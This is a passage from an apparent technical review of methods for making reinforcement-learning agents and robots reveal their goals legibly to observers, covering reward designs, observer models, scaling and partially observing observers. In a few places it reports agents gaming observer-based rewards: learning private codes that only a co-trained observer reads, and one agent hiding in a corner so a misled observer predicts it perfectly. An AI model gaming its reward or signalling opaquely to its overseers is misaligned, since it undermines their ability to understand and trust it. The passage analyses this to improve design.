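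Like PoLMDP's score, the KL divergence is never negative, so a positive w also encourages delay. With two equally likely goals, the bonus is at most w per step. Strouse and colleagues used γ = 0.8, so an agent that signalled forever on the grid could earn a total bonus of at most 0.025 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.125, far less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, the limit would be 2.5.

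### Private codes

Mutual information measures what an observer could infer with complete knowledge of the agent's policy. Always turning left for goal A and right for goal B gives 1 bit of mutual information, and so does the reverse. But an observer who expects efficient action, and doesn't know that the agent has reversed its turns, would give the true goal a probability of only 0.12 after seeing one.

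To see the difference, the builder can score each policy by the beliefs of a fixed observer, using 1 + log₂ b(g\*) averaged over the two goals. This is the logarithmic reward from earlier, shifted and rescaled so that an undecided observer gives 0 and a certain, correct one gives 1. Here the observer uses the Bayesian update with β = 1:

| Policy | Average cost | Information, bits | Score with fixed observer, bits |
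|---|---|---|---|
| Middle for both goals | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 4.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Left for A, middle for B | 4.5 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Left for A, right for B | 5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Right for A, left for B | 7 | 1 | −2.07 |

The score with a fixed observer cannot exceed the information. The two are equal for the Boltzmann policy because the observer's assumptions about it are correct.

The fully reversed code is unlikely to survive training in this example, since it earns two units less reward than the natural one. But another code, in which the agent turns left for A and takes the middle road for B, earns more task reward because it avoids a detour on the way to B. It also carries a full bit. Someone who knows the code can infer B from the missing left turn, while the fixed observer's probability for B stays at 0.5. Under the information objective, this policy or its mirror image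 is best for any w above 0.5. Under the fixed-observer score, the middle road earns no bonus, so the agent makes the detour for either goal once w exceeds about 1.2.

If signaling does not reduce the task reward, that reward does not prevent the agent from learning an arbitrary code. Suppose the middle road has two lanes, each with a cost of 4 for either goal. Using the left lane for A and the right lane for B conveys 1 bit at no extra cost. So does the opposite rule, and chance determines which one the agent learns. Under either rule, an observer who expects efficient action learns nothing about the goal from the lane, because both lanes are equally efficient.

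The grid experiment allowed a code of this kind. Going up is equally useful for reaching either corner, but Strouse and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for sharing may go up for one goal but not the other. The second agent could learn this code because it trained with the same frozen policy it was later tested with. Strouse and colleagues also trained ten such observers for each agent and reported the best. This is a fair test if the only observer will be a program that can practise with the agent, but it does not show what a newcomer would understand. To make the agent's behaviour clear to a newcomer, the builder has to tie the information objective to a model of the observer.

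### Correcting a trained policy

Persiani and Hellström do this in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*. Their agent first learns an ordinary policy for each goal. When it acts, it replaces the Q-value of each action with

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a, g\*) + α × ln b(g\* | s, a)

where b(g\* | s, a) is the belief of an undecided observer who sees only this action. On the three roads with β = 1, the corrected values are −5 − 0.13α for left and −4 − 0.69α for the middle. The agent therefore turns left if α is above about 1.8.

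The learning algorithm stays the same, and the builder can change α without retraining the agent. But the Q-values are still computed as if the agent will pursue only its task after the current step, so an agent with two equally long routes has no reason to prefer the one that will offer a clearer turn later. The information reward of Strouse and colleagues gives it a reason, because that reward counts towards future returns.

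On an empty 7 × 7 grid with three goals in the corners, the ordinary agent walked to a wall next to its goal and then followed that wall. The agent with α = 1 chose the wall that did not also lead to another goal. When its goal was the corner between the other two, it kept to the middle of the grid.

A harder test used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, in tunnels 200 cells long and 12 wide. The agent saw 20 cells ahead. It earned 1 for each cell of its own colour, and hitting an obstacle subtracted 10 and ended the episode. Persiani and Hellström trained the network on 30,000 tunnels with a single colour, then combined four tunnels to make the observer's task ambiguous. These are averages over 200 episodes:

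| α | Share of own colour's reward | Share of other colours' rewards | Tunnels completed | Belief in true colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

Random guessing would give the true colour a probability of 0.25, so the ordinary agent revealed very little. The correction made the agent avoid other colours, although the formula has no term for them. Persiani and Hellström conclude that performance drops noticeably only at high values of α. This is true of the reward, but even the smallest correction raised the share of failed tunnels from 1% to 5%, which would matter a great deal if the obstacles were people.

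The tunnels also show an advantage over methods that need a goal location. The agent prefers a kind of cell rather than a particular destination, and the observer infers this preference. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) includes the same correction in a broader design for interpretable agents.

### Errors that look like signals

A neural network's Q-values are never exact, and their errors can distort an observer model's inferences. In the example with two lanes, every correct Q-value is −4. Suppose the network's value for the left lane is 0.5 too high for A and 0.5 too low for B, with the opposite errors for the right lane. After the agent takes the left lane, the observer model gives A a probability of 0.73 with β = 1 and 0.95 with β = 3. The agent then uses the left lane to signal that it is bound for A, but a real observer learns nothing from this. So an objective based on an inaccurate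 observer model can still lead to private codes.

An agent that chooses the action with the highest score tends to favour actions whose scores are overestimated. These errors are likely to be largest for actions the agent has rarely tried in training, such as steering into an obstacle. This may explain some of the crashes in the tunnels, though Persiani and Hellström attribute the losses to a correction strong enough to override the original policy.

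The agent and observer used the same network and so shared its errors, which may have made the reported beliefs too high. A builder can check for this by training a second network from a different random initialization and using it as the observer in the final test.

### Rewards from a simulated observer

Another approach is to have an observer guess the agent's goal during training and to reward the agent when the observer guesses well. Bied and Chetouani (2020), in *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories*, compared three simulated observers with ordinary Q-learning without an observer. The observers differed in how they estimated the likelihood that the agent was heading for its target. Possible measures include the distance to the goal, the cost of the path so far relative to the best path, and the formula of Dragan and colleagues. In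 five environments, the agents with an observer learned significantly more legible trajectories. However, the legibility scores were also calculated, not given by people, so the result shows that the agents learned what the observers rewarded but not that people would understand them. Persiani and Hellström add that distances are easy to define for a robot's arm but can be hard to define for other kinds of state.

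Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward the agent for reducing the observer's uncertainty, measured as entropy. With two goals, entropy is 1 bit when the observer is undecided and 0 when certain. A left turn on the three roads raises the belief in A to 0.88 and lowers the entropy to 0.53, so the agent earns 0.47. But an agent bound for A would earn the same reward by turning right, because the observer would become equally confident of B.

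The reward can discourage the agent from correcting the observer's mistake. Suppose the agent is heading for A, but the observer gives A a probability of only 0.1. Turning left raises this probability to 0.45, but the agent loses 0.52 bits of reward because the observer becomes less certain. Turning right lowers it to 0.015, and the agent gains 0.36 bits. Only the task reward counters this incentive. Rewarding the agent for the observer's belief in the true goal avoids the problem without extra computation.

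In a maze with six exits, the method helped the observer recognise the agent's goal sooner. The ordinary agent was heading for exit F, but at steps 7 to 9 the observer thought it was probably heading for B, and recognised F only at step 11. With the legible agent, the observer recognised the goal at step 8. The observer always assumed the ordinary agent's policy, so the legible agent and the observer could not develop a private code.

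### Rewards from people

A robot can learn to move legibly from people's reactions, without a formula for legibility. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017), a humanoid robot reached for one of several coloured buttons, and a person had to press a button of the same colour as soon as they were confident of the robot's choice. The robot's reward depended on how quickly and successfully the two completed the task. Ambiguous movements made the person wait or press the wrong button, so the reward favoured legible ones. Grizou's *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* describes the learning method as policy improvement with stochastic optimization, in which the robot tries random variations of its movement and shifts towards the ones that score best.

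In an experiment with thirty people, movements optimized for one person were also more legible to others. This suggests that the robot had not merely developed a code that only its partner could understand. The experiments with trained observers lack such evidence. How well the movements worked for everyone depended on how the program represented them, so robots trained this way may not all be equally clear to strangers.

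The drawback is that this takes a lot of human time. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) rates the cost of evaluating a movement as "very high" for the method of Busch and colleagues and "low" for one by Zhao and colleagues, who replace the person with a neural network. According to *SLOT-V* (2022), they train the network on demonstrations to predict which goal an observer would expect after seeing part of an arm's movement. The prediction then serves as the reward for an RL agent. The network can make as many predictions as training needs, but the agent may find movements unlike any in the demonstrations, for which the network's predictions are unreliable.

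*SLOT-V* also objects that a policy learned in one environment is hard to transfer to another, and that optimal demonstrations of legible movement are hard to obtain. It therefore learns a model of the observer and uses a planner to choose movements.

### Learning a legibility function from examples

In *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2025) learn the legibility reward from demonstrations instead of experts' numerical ratings, which they consider subjective, inconsistent and, for complex problems, too laborious to collect. Their first method learns only a legibility function, while the second also learns the ordinary reward and balances the two.

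The second method in *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) starts with two sets of example trajectories, one efficient and one legible. Inverse reinforcement learning first estimates the task reward R from the efficient set and the legibility function L from the legible set. The method then forms several weighted sums, ωR + (1 − ω)L, and arranges them in a matrix. It factors this matrix into two smaller nonnegative matrices, which give improved estimates of R and L and a new weight.

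The efficient examples help IRL distinguish turns that signal the agent's goal from turns that reflect a preference for a particular road. If the agent turned left in every example where it was heading to A, the simplest explanation would be that the left road has a higher reward.

Demonstrations still depend on a model of the observer. People who produce legible examples have to imagine what an observer would think, and their mistakes carry over into the learned function. If a program produces the examples with a formula such as PoLMDP's, IRL can at best recover that formula. The approach is most useful when people can demonstrate a clear movement but cannot explain what makes it clear.

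### When the observer learns too

In their 2024 multi-agent work, Liu and colleagues train the agent and the observer together. A leader and a follower move through a 10 × 16 maze with four exits. Only the leader knows which exit is correct, and both must reach it at the same time. Success adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.1. The leader also receives w times the reduction in the KL divergence between the follower's belief and the true exit. At the end of each episode, the follower learns which exit was correct and updates its model of the leader.

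With w = 0.01, the average score was 0.89, compared with 0.54 for two agents trained separately with ordinary Q-learning. Li reports this as an 89% improvement, but the figures give 65%. As w increased, the share of episodes in which the follower guessed correctly rose from below 70% to nearly 100%, and the portion of the episode it needed fell from nearly half to about a quarter. However, the score dropped sharply at w = 0.1, presumably because the leader spent too much effort on signalling, so better guesses alone don't show that w is well chosen.

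The follower's ability to recognise goals accounts for part of the gain over ordinary Q-learning, so a fairer comparison is with the same setup with w set to 0. The legibility reward raised the success rate from 15% to 20% with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and by 10% with a deep Q-network.

Joint training makes private codes easier to form. In the two-lane example, suppose the observer counts past trips, starting with one imaginary trip to each goal in each lane. If the first real trip to A happens to use the left lane, the observer's belief in A for that lane rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent now gets more reward for using the left lane to reach A, which strengthens the association. After five such trips, the belief is 6/7. If the first trip had used the right lane, the opposite code would have formed.

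The reward for the same action also changes as the observer learns. A deep Q-network usually learns from a buffer of stored experiences, and the algorithm of Liu and colleagues stores each reward as it was first calculated. A left-lane trip from early training may stay in the buffer with a reward based on a belief of 1/2, long after the observer has learned to associate the lane with A. The builder can store the trajectories and recalculate the rewards, or hold the observer fixed for many episodes at a time.

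*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) avoids some of this instability by training in two phases, so that the teacher's skills do not depend on what the learner currently believes. The teacher first learns to reach every goal, using one policy that takes the goal as input. It then uses Bayesian inference to choose less ambiguous demonstrations, and a learner earns a reward for inferring the goal correctly.

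People also adapt to an agent, as they did to the fixed tie-breaking rule in the mazes of Lepers and colleagues. If a robot trains with the same person for an hour, its reward may rise because the person has learned its habits, even if its movements have not become clearer. Telling whether the movements themselves became clearer requires testing the robot with new observers.

Another risk is that the agent moves in loops to collect the legibility reward repeatedly. Liu and colleagues argue that a loop earns no extra reward if the observer holds the same belief every time the agent returns to a state. This is correct if γ is 1. With γ = 0.9, a loop that first reduces the divergence by 1 and then increases it by 1 earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 before weighting, because the later loss is discounted. This type of reward only encourages early signals if γ is below 1. The problem is harmless in their maze,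 where w = 0.01 reduces the gain to 0.001 and two moves carry a penalty of about 0.2. The Bayesian follower doesn't satisfy the condition anyway, because its belief depends on what the leader did during the loop.

### The largest tasks so far

The training methods differ most in who or what infers the goal, and researchers have tried them on tasks of quite different sizes:

| Method | What infers the goal in training | Largest task |
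|---|---|---|
| Information term (Strouse and colleagues) | Nothing | Small grid games with two goals |
| Corrected Q-values (Persiani and Hellström) | The agent's own network | Tunnels of 12 × 200 cells, four colours |
| Entropy reward (Liu and colleagues, 2023) | A fixed simulated observer | Maze with six exits |
| Joint task reward (Busch and colleagues) | A person | A humanoid robot pressing buttons |
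| Joint training (Liu and colleagues, 2024) | Agents that also learn | Three agents, six landmarks, continuous movement |

In the task with six landmarks, the first agent knows the destination, the second watches the first, and the third can watch only the second. The best version with a legibility reward scored −1.39, while the best of the other algorithms scored −1.88. Those algorithms also lacked goal recognition, so the legibility reward may explain only part of the difference. Li also reports a test of the method in SMAClite, a simplified version of a StarCraft combat benchmark. After 10,000 training episodes, its win rate fluctuated by less than 0.15, compared with more than 0.5 for a standard multi-agent algorithm. This suggests that training was more stable, but win rates do not measure whether the agents understood each other's goals.

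Recent work with robot arms uses larger neural networks on simpler choices. Nguyen, Chiu and colleagues trained an arm by RL and imitation, taking the observer's viewpoint into account, and tested it with people. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates a movement by gradually removing noise, and lets the user adjust how legible the movement is. The robot reaches for one of two blocks, in a two-dimensional simulation and with a simulated arm. One score adds up the squared distances from the wrong block, with more weight on early steps.

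Li concludes that current methods struggle with large tasks, moving obstacles and changing goals. The review covers mazes, robots, driving and StarCraft, but not agents based on language models. Researchers do not yet seem to have published a method for training such agents to reveal their goals through their actions.

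## Scaling to many goals and large state spaces

Most of the agents in the previous section had two to six possible goals, but a warehouse robot may be heading for any of several hundred shelves, and a household robot may have a goal that nobody listed in advance. Problems of this size slow some parts of the computation much more than others and limit what an observer can infer.

### Where the computation goes

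A program that computes a legible policy has to work out how good each action is for every possible goal, what an observer would infer from it, and what the agent should do as a result:

| | Belief tracking | PoLMDP | Transparent planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values for the goals | One MDP per goal | One MDP per goal | A cost estimate per goal for every state examined |
| The observer's inference | One product per goal at every step of every possible future | One score per state and action, with no belief | One likelihood per goal for every state examined |
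| The agent's own actions | A belief grid for every state, or a tree of futures | One more MDP | A search through possible continuations |

PoLMDP's computation grows linearly with both the number of goals and the number of states. In Faria, Melo and Paiva's test mazes, a robot can wait or move in four directions, and each action has at most two outcomes, so one round of value iteration sums at most ten terms per state for each goal. With 5,625 states and six goals, PoLMDP solves seven MDPs. Running 200 rounds for each takes fewer than 80 million terms, which an ordinary computer should handle in seconds. A robot that may have any of N goals needs a legible policy for each, so it has to solve 2N MDPs.

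Belief tracking starts from the same Q-values. With the 10,000 simulations and 50-step horizon that Miura and Zilberstein used in 2024, UCT may have to update the observer's belief 500,000 times before each move, with one product per goal in each update. This work grows only in proportion to the number of goals. Longer tasks are a bigger problem for UCT, because a fixed number of simulations covers less of the tree of possible futures. A belief grid can handle long tasks, but the number of grid points grows steeply with the number of goals.

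Transparent planning avoids storing a value for every state, but in the worst case its computation grows with the square of the number of goals. Each goal adds about a hundred rounded belief values that can count as new facts, so the planner may keep more states. For every state, it also has to estimate a likelihood for each goal.

Persiani and Hellström fix the number of candidate plans, but their recogniser has to solve a planning problem for each goal after every step of every plan. The optimal plans in their logistics problems average 31 steps. With 200 candidates of that length, the recogniser would have to solve about 25,000 planning problems for four goals and more than 600,000 for 100 goals, or fewer if some plans begin in the same way and can share results.

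Learning the values instead of computing them does not help by itself. The agent in *The Mirror Agent Model* still needs a separate policy for each colour.

### L-MDP and PoLMDP in larger mazes

*Guess what I'm doing* directly compares how L-MDP and PoLMDP scale. Faria, Melo and Paiva tested seven goal counts between 3 and 10 in a 25 × 25 maze. In a separate test, they varied the maze size from 40 to 5,625 states, with six goals in every maze except the smallest, which had room for only three. For each setting, they drew 250 pairs of a starting state and a goal, and gave each method up to two hours per pair to find a route.

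PoLMDP succeeded every time, but the L-MDP solver failed on about 40 to 60% of the pairs in most settings, and on 4 to 13% in the mazes with 100 states or fewer. PoLMDP's computing time also rose much more slowly as the mazes grew. A PoLMDP policy covers every starting state, so 250 pairs with six possible goals need only six policies, while UCT has to search again for each pair.

The average times probably understate the gap. So many L-MDP runs failed that Faria, Melo and Paiva kept only 100 pairs per setting, all of which both methods had solved. They discarded the slowest runs and, where more than 100 pairs remained, drew 100 at random. The comparison of legibility therefore covers only the easier cases. Each method did better on its own measure of legibility, as expected since it maximizes that measure, but the differences were not significant in the test that varied the number of goals.

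The maze also never requires the robot to correct a false impression after bad luck, a situation in which belief tracking has a lot to offer. Moves fail 15% of the time, but a failed move leaves the robot where it is. Faria, Melo and Paiva chose this over veering off course so that a failure would not affect legibility.

Even the largest maze, with 5,625 states, is small for a planning problem. Adding a second robot's position to the state raises the number of states to almost 32 million, and adding a third robot's raises it to 178 billion. PoLMDP's computation grows only in proportion to the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state.

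### What changes with hundreds of goals

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with 100 doors and is heading for door 60. All doors are equally likely at first, and the observer rules out each one the robot passes. After 50 doors, the observer's belief in door 60 has risen only from 0.01 to 0.02. Just before the robot reaches door 60, it is still only 0.024.

If the reward is the probability of the true goal, the robot gains almost nothing by ruling out half of a long list of goals. Cutting 100 equally likely goals to 50 raises the probability by 0.01, while cutting two to one raises it by 0.5. In a weighted sum with weight w on this reward, a detour that lowers the task reward by one unit and improves the belief for one step is worthwhile only if w is above 100 in the first case and above 2 in the second. The logarithmic reward rises by 0.69 in both cases, so it suits long lists better.

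PoLMDP's scores also shrink as the number of goals grows. If all Q-values are between 0 and 1, as in Faria's food-collecting experiments, and β = 1, no action can score above 0.027 with 100 goals. Even in the best case, β has to be about 4.6 for an action to score 0.5. A transparent planner would need finer rounding, because with 300 goals an undecided observer gives each a probability of 0.003, which rounds to zero. The planner may then discard a state that makes the true goal 40% more likely. Very small rewards can also make it hard for a solver to find a good policy. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, HSVI had this problem in a maze with three goals once the observer was nearly sure of the right one.

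Movement alone may not show which of two nearby goals an agent is pursuing. If travelling between the goals costs d in either direction, the costs of reaching them from any given place differ by at most d. Under Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, the whole movement can then change the odds between them by a factor of at most exp(2d). For d = 0.1, an observer who starts undecided between the two can give the true goal a probability of at most 0.55, even when the agent arrives. To tell which goal it is, the observer has to wait until the agent stops or picks something up.

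If the goal can be any point on a table, each single point has a probability of zero, and a reward for the belief in the exact goal no longer makes sense. An OAMDP can instead reward the agent for how close the observer's guess is likely to be:

R = −Σ b(g) × distance(g, g\*)

An observer who considers doors 58 to 62 equally likely gives door 60 a probability of only 0.2, but a random guess among the five would miss door 60 by just 1.2 doors on average. For a continuous space, the sum becomes an integral, which a program can approximate by sampling points.

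Goals that are unknown in advance cause a different problem. Bayes' rule divides by a sum over all possible goals, which requires a list.

### Remedies tried on legible agents

Signalling a group of goals before a single goal can shorten the list. For example, if 100 shelves stand in ten aisles of ten, the robot can first show which aisle it is heading for and then which shelf. An undecided observer then starts with a probability of 0.1 for the right aisle instead of 0.01 for the right shelf. If the program treats each aisle's entrance as a single goal, it also solves only ten MDPs in the first stage instead of 100. Li similarly suggests combining legibility methods with ways of breaking a task into parts.

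Sometimes an observer only needs to know which group a robot's goal belongs to. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes earlier work that extended legible motion to goal regions, so that a robot could signal whether it would pass an oncoming person on the left or the right. That person doesn't need to know the robot's destination. Similarly, the j-legible plans in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* can leave the observer with a short list of goals instead of a single one. But left and right are only two groups, so this work does not show whether people can follow signals through several levels of grouping.

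Another option is to consider only the closest rival. *Legible Shared Autonomy* scores an action by

log π(a | s, g\*) − max log π(a | s, g)

where the maximum is over all goals except g\*. In a simulation with 20 people, two objects were only about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point. Halfway through the movement, participants correctly named the goal that the robot had inferred in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance and in 96% with a moderate weight on legibility. With 15 people and a real arm, the two objects were 8 cm apart. Legible movements took 12% longer, but people's control effort fell by 27%.

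Movement can therefore separate some close neighbours. However, these experiments used only two objects, so they do not test whether it is safe to ignore all rivals but the closest. Suppose an action is three times as likely for the true goal as for each of 50 rivals. The formula gives the same score as it would with one rival, but an observer who was undecided beforehand would give the true goal a probability of 3/53, or about 0.06, instead of 0.75. Finding the closest rival also requires checking all of them. This is quick here because the model uses straight-line distances, but in a maze the program would still need values for every goal.

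A neural network can take in all the goals at once. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, the program places a bell-shaped probability distribution around each goal and calculates the probability of the true goal at every point in space. The diffusion model uses the resulting image to generate a path. Adding goals changes the image but not its size, so the network does not have to grow. But the program still sums over a finite list of goals, and the experiments used only two blocks and no human participants.

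*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) makes the goal an input, so one network can produce movements towards different goals. The only other observation is the robot's current state, which does not show where the rival goals are. With these observations alone, the network cannot switch the direction of the robot's swing when a rival goal moves from the left of the target to the right.

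### Remedies tried only for recognition

Other remedies come from research on goal recognition, where the observed agent usually isn't trying to make its goal clear. A legible agent could use a recogniser as its observer model, but researchers have tested the following methods only for recognition.

A goal-conditioned policy or value function takes the goal as an input, so one network can replace a separate network for each goal. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025), which introduces a recogniser called DRACO, identifies learning a policy for each goal as the most demanding step and suggests goal-conditioned learning as a remedy. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) trained one policy for every point in a four-room maze using hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt to reach one point as a successful attempt to reach another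 point along the way. Training took about two million updates. A policy for a single goal took about 300,000 updates in one run and had not converged after two million in another. Even if every single-goal policy trained as quickly as in the faster run, the general policy would need fewer updates in total once there were seven or more goals. These results are preliminary and do not show how accurately the policy recognises goals.

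A network's errors are more likely to look like signals of a legible agent's goal when the possible goals are close together. If the correct Q-values of an action for two neighbouring goals differ by only 0.1, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions can reverse the inference about which goal the action indicates. The network may make similar errors for neighbouring goals, which would partly cancel, but this needs testing.

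A recogniser can also learn to compare behaviour directly. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) trains a network to turn each sequence of states and actions into a list of numbers, so that sequences leading to the same goal have similar lists. When a new goal appears, the recogniser needs just one example of an agent heading for it. It then picks the goal whose example is most similar to the observed behaviour. Adapting to a new set of goals took 87 seconds with a robot arm and 36 seconds in a parking task, where DRACO needed ten hours for five goals.

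A legible agent needs an observer that recognises goals early, but GRAML is least accurate early in a sequence. Given the first 30% of a sequence and about five possible goals on average, it picked the right goal in 35 to 51% of cases, depending on the environment. Many of these beginnings may have been ambiguous to any observer. In the parking task, accuracy also fell as Shamir and Mirsky added goals. The benchmark in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) has only 3 to 9 active goals per problem, so it tests whether recognisers can adapt to new goals but not whether they can handle hundreds.

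The builder would also have to convert GRAML's similarity scores into probabilities to use them in a legibility reward. Like other learned observers, GRAML may be unreliable for movements unlike its training data, such as deliberate detours.

People can infer goals without being given a list of possibilities. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people an agent stacking lettered blocks and asked them to type in any words it might be spelling. The blocks allowed between 145 and 807 English words, depending on the scenario. Exact Bayesian inference has to plan for every word, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of words. They propose a model that considers only a few. For example, it might complete INK to PINK, then drop that guess if the agent puts T on top of P, because that move would be wasteful for someone spelling PINK.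 With only two guesses at a time, the model matched people's answers slightly better than exact inference did (an overlap of 0.36 versus 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match).

If people infer goals in this way, a legible agent has to do more than rule out other goals. An observer may fail to think of an uncommon word even when the agent's actions fit no other word. It might help to build a recognisable part of the word first and avoid fragments that suggest a more common one, since people in the study sometimes held on to wrong guesses after a misleading start. Current methods for legible planning are not designed to do this, because they assume that the observer is already considering the true goal.

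## Handling observers with partial views and observers who are teammates

Nearly all the methods so far assume that the observer sees every state and action and is passive, which are the third and first of the OAMDP's five assumptions. The third fails if a security guard sees a delivery robot only when it passes a camera, and the first fails if a colleague guesses where the robot is going and walks there to help.

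### What an observer learns from seeing nothing

In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet drop the third assumption. Their partially observable OAMDP (PO-OAMDP) adds a set of observations, which can include "nothing", and a function O(a, s′, o) that gives the probability that the observer receives observation o when action a leads to state s′.

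The observer now needs a belief about the state, which includes both the agent's location and its goal. As before, the observer assumes that the agent follows a Boltzmann policy. The update is the standard filtering formula for hidden Markov models:

b′(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) × π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a) × O(a, s′, o)

The sum over every previous state s and action a adds up all the ways the agent could have reached s′, weighting each by how well it explains what the observer saw. The belief in a goal is the total probability of all states with that goal.

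Suppose that a camera covers only the left of the three roads, that β = 1 and that both goals are equally likely at first. If the agent appears on the left road, the observer's belief in A is 0.88, as before. If the camera shows nothing after the first turn, the observer's belief is:

| | On the middle road | On the right road |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for A | 0.414 | 0.021 |
| Bound for B | 0.414 | 0.152 |

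The rows add up to 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B. An empty picture is weak evidence for B, because an agent heading for A would have been more likely to turn left.

For an agent bound for A, the left turn now raises the observer's belief in A from 0.43 to 0.88. This gain of 0.45 exceeds the 0.38 under a full view because an observer who sees the agent take the middle road now favors the wrong goal. The weight w at which the gain from this one step offsets the detour falls from 2.6 to 2.2. An agent bound for B has no reason to turn right, because the camera shows nothing on either the right or the middle road.

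An unreliable camera makes the detour less attractive. If it detects an agent on the left road only half the time, a left turn raises the expected belief in A from 0.47 to 0.68, and the threshold for w rises to 4.9.

### Detours into view

One of the paper's mazes is a seven-by-seven grid, including walls, with three possible goals. The observer can see only one row, which the agent has to cross. An agent bound for the middle goal would probably enter this row at its centre on the second step. An agent bound for the left goal stays hidden on that step, so the observer sees nothing and considers the middle goal less likely. The agent then enters the row left of centre, takes another visible step to the left, and goes to its goal.

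In another maze, the left goal has two routes, and the longer one has more visible cells. The agent takes the short route if the observer always notices it in a visible cell, but if the observer notices it only half the time, the agent takes the long route, where it has more chances to be seen without stopping to wait. Taking the long route raises the discounted travel cost from 0.08 under the most efficient policy to 0.10, and improves the combined score for travel and belief from −3.26 to −3.02.

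### Beliefs about things other than a fixed goal

A PO-OAMDP replaces the OAMDP's fixed type with a target variable, ψ = φ(s, a, s′), which can change at every step. The builder chooses φ based on what the observer should know. If φ returns the agent's current goal, the agent can be legible even when that goal changes along the way. If φ returns the next action or state, the same model covers predictability. The agent's reward can depend on the states, the action, and the observer's belief about the target variable before and after each step.

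Judging by the experiments of Baker and colleagues, a model that allows the agent's goal to change would probably suit human observers, but Lepers, Thomas and Buffet use fixed goals in all their legibility experiments.

In their predictability experiments, an agent rewarded only for making its next action predictable went to a hidden corner and chose "down" forever. The observer wrongly believed the agent was somewhere else, where "down" was the sensible move, and so predicted every action correctly. Adding the ordinary travel cost fixed this. The agent then passed through a visible cell early, so the observer could tell which route it was on. It scored −1.61 for predicting the next action, against −3.41 for the most efficient policy. For predicting the next state, the scores were −2.46 and −8.40.

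The target variable can also describe the world instead of the agent. Suppose an observer wants to know whether two office doors are locked but cannot see them. If a robot reappears in a place it can reach only through both doors, the observer learns that both are unlocked, while a shorter route might reveal this for only one. A robot chasing an intruder whom the observer cannot see can also choose a path on which the robot is often visible, so that the observer can infer where the intruder is. The paper proposes these uses but does not test them.

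### Computing with a partial view

The exact problem is still PSPACE-complete when the observer has a partial view, but the observer's belief is much larger because it covers locations as well as goals. The seven-by-seven maze with three goals has up to 147 combinations of cell and goal. At a resolution of 10, a grid of beliefs over the three goals has 66 points, but a grid over all 147 combinations would have almost two quadrillion.

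The HSVI search described earlier avoids such a grid by storing bounds only for the beliefs it visits. LORIA's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2025), the annual report of the authors' research team, describes a newer version that also uses cone-shaped bounds. These bounds limit how fast the value can change, so a result for one belief also constrains nearby beliefs. The cones presumably help only where the value changes gradually.

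The method also requires the agent to know exactly what the observer has perceived. The conference version of the paper notes that this is realistic in particular when observations are deterministic, as with a fixed camera that never fails. It is less realistic when the observer is a pedestrian who might be looking at a phone. If the agent cannot tell whether the observer noticed it at each step, ten steps in view produce up to 1,024 possible histories, each of which may lead to a different belief. The agent would then need probabilities over the observer's beliefs, which OAMDPs were designed to avoid.

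### A leader whose teammate has to guess

In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria and colleagues studied observers who act on what they infer. Each team has a leader, who knows the order in which the team must complete its targets, and a follower, who does not. Only the leader tries to be legible. The follower uses Bayesian inference to guess the next target from the leader's actions, then acts optimally for that target.

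The leader maximizes PoLMDP's legibility score in one condition and follows an ordinary optimal policy in the other. The follower is of the same type in both. The leader learns its legible policy through deep multi-agent training in two stages. All agents first learn to do the task well, and then the leader learns to maximize the legibility score while its teammate's policy stays fixed.

In the foraging task, two agents collect six food items on a grid. Neither can pick up an item alone, so a follower who goes to the wrong item delays the team. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations per condition on each of seven grid sizes. In the pursuit task, two hunters must surround seven prey one after another, while the prey stay as far from the hunters as they can. For this task, the researchers ran 200 simulations per condition on each of three grid sizes.

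The paper's test statistics (Mann–Whitney U) can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen run with a legible leader beats a randomly chosen run with an ordinary leader, counting ties as half. A value of 50% would mean no difference:

| Task and grid | Follower recognises targets sooner | Team finishes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 × 5 | 57% | Not significant |
| Foraging, 6 × 6 | 61% | 58% |
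| Foraging, 7 × 7 | 62% | 60% |
| Foraging, 8 × 8 | 72% | Not significant |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 | 76% | 59% |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 | 79% | 59% |
| Foraging, 20 × 20 | 75% | 57% |
| Pursuit, 10 × 10 | 77% | 79% |
| Pursuit, 15 × 15 | 62% | Not significant |
| Pursuit, 20 × 20 | Not significant | Not significant |

The paper prints p = 0.08 for recognition on the smallest foraging grid but calls the result significant. The test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.008, so 0.08 is probably a misprint.

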